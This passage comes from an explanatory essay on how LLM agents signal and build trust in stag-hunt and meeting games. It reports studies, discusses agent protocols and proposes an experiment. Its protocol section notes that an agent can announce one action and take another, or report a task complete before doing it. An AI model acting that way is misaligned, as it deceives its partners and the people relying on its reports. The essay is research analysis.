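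In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating language from mere signalling. They let GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 exchange either English sentences or rows of ten numbers with no agreed meaning. Each model again played only against a copy of itself, and they told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish.

In the stag hunt, talking in plain English sometimes led agents to choose stag less often. When one DeepSeek agent was cooperative and the other selfish, they chose stag 37 per cent of the time after talking in English and more than 81 per cent in every other condition. Two selfish Claude agents chose stag 4 per cent of the time with English and 59 per cent with decimal numbers. Agents may recognise a partner's selfish attitude more easily from a sentence than from a row of numbers, in which case better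 understanding would reduce trust. But the effects varied so much between models and games that no single explanation is likely to cover them all.

GPT-4o and Claude Haiku most often sent the same number in each game: 4 in the stag hunt and 5, 3 and 1 in the other three. Each number matches what both players get when they cooperate, which in one game is a penalty. The two models, from different developers, made these choices without any practice, which suggests that the numbers might carry some shared meaning between them. But Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3 mostly sent 1, so some pairs of models from different developers could easily misread each other's signals.

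Buscemi and colleagues also checked whether players reacted to the numbers. In single-round games, choices depended on the numbers in 21 of 60 testable combinations of model, game and personality, and in none of 53 when a computer program supplied random numbers. But choices also depended on the numbers in 23 of 57 combinations when the models had produced them without being told to communicate, so a listener can evidently respond to a pattern that the sender never meant as a message.

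### What a common message format settles

Developers have begun to standardise how agents connect to each other and to other software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives AI applications a common way to find and use outside tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents describe their abilities, exchange messages and keep track of shared tasks. Formats like these solve part of the meaning problem, because an agent doesn't have to work out which events are messages, unlike the people in the experiment who could communicate only by moving around a grid.

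But a shared format doesn't guarantee that a statement is true. Suppose Artemis and Calliope each send an agent to play for them, and the protocol has a field for the intended action. Artemis's agent writes "stag" in it. Calliope's agent can read the field, and a digital signature lets it check who sent the message and that nobody altered it. Artemis's agent can still hunt hare, and in Aumann's game it would have written "stag" whichever animal it planned to hunt. Similarly, an agent can report a task as complete in the correct format before doing the work.

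A protocol could also keep a record of promises, which could settle whether a promise was still in force. The models in the workplace chat got this wrong. *Empty Commitments* points to research from around 2000 that gave promises between software agents a formal life cycle. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* reports that an agent can keep the record itself if somebody also gives it the rule about who may release a promise.

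To help with trust, the protocol could require a deposit that an agent loses if it breaks its word. In Aumann's stag hunt, any deposit above 1 would make lying pointless, for the same reason that Artemis's sacrifice was convincing. Unlike the sacrifice, the deposit would cost an honest agent nothing, because the agent would get it back, but the promise would no longer be cheap talk.

### An experiment that would separate the two problems

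None of these studies has models from different developers communicate in invented symbols, so none shows how much shared language contributes. An experiment could measure this by using the same pairs of models and the same kinds of message in both a meeting game and a stag hunt.

In the meeting game, the experimenters would choose one of four restaurants at random and tell only the speaker, who would send one message to the listener. The listener would then pick a restaurant. The random choice would prevent the two models from succeeding just because they favoured the same restaurant, and without a message they would meet 25 per cent of the time on average. Neither would have any reason to mislead the other, so every failure would be due to misunderstanding.

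In the stag hunt, the speaker would announce one of two actions before both players chose. The instructions should use neutral names for the actions, because models have probably learned about the stag hunt from textbooks. Apart from the message, the instructions should be identical in every condition, and they should not advise the players to coordinate. Each pair would play only once, so neither player could learn a code or build a reputation.

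The experiment would use four kinds of message. The invented symbols should be new in every game and should not be numbers, because models tend to match numbers to the payoffs. The experimenters should show each player the symbols and the options in a separate random order, so that "first symbol, first restaurant" wouldn't work as a code.

| Message | Meeting game | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | Shows how cautious the models are |
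| Ordinary words | Close to 100% if they understand each other | Depends on trust |
| Invented symbols | 25%, unless training has given them similar associations | Probably close to the result with no message |
| Invented symbols with a shared dictionary | Close to the result with words | Close to the result with words |

The dictionary is the most important comparison because it can solve only the problem of meaning. If pairs with a dictionary always met at the restaurant but still hunted hare, only a lack of trust could explain it.

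A second version of the stag hunt would help to show whether the incentive to lie damages trust. If a hare were always worth 7.875, a hare hunter would gain nothing by lying, but the threshold for hunting stag would be the same as in Aumann's game. If the models relied on promises in this version but not in Aumann's, a higher threshold could not explain the difference.

With one model from each of three developers, there would be nine combinations of speaker and listener, and in three of them a model would play with a copy of itself. Comparing those three with the other six would show how much earlier experiments had gained from pairing a model with itself. Using four kinds of message and three games would make 108 conditions. With 400 games in each, the experimenters could measure a true success rate of 25 per cent to within about four percentage points.

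That would take 43,200 games and at most about 130,000 model calls. Shi and colleagues made roughly 504,000 calls for *When Agents Lie*, at an estimated cost of $1,685, so at similar prices the experiment might cost less than $500.
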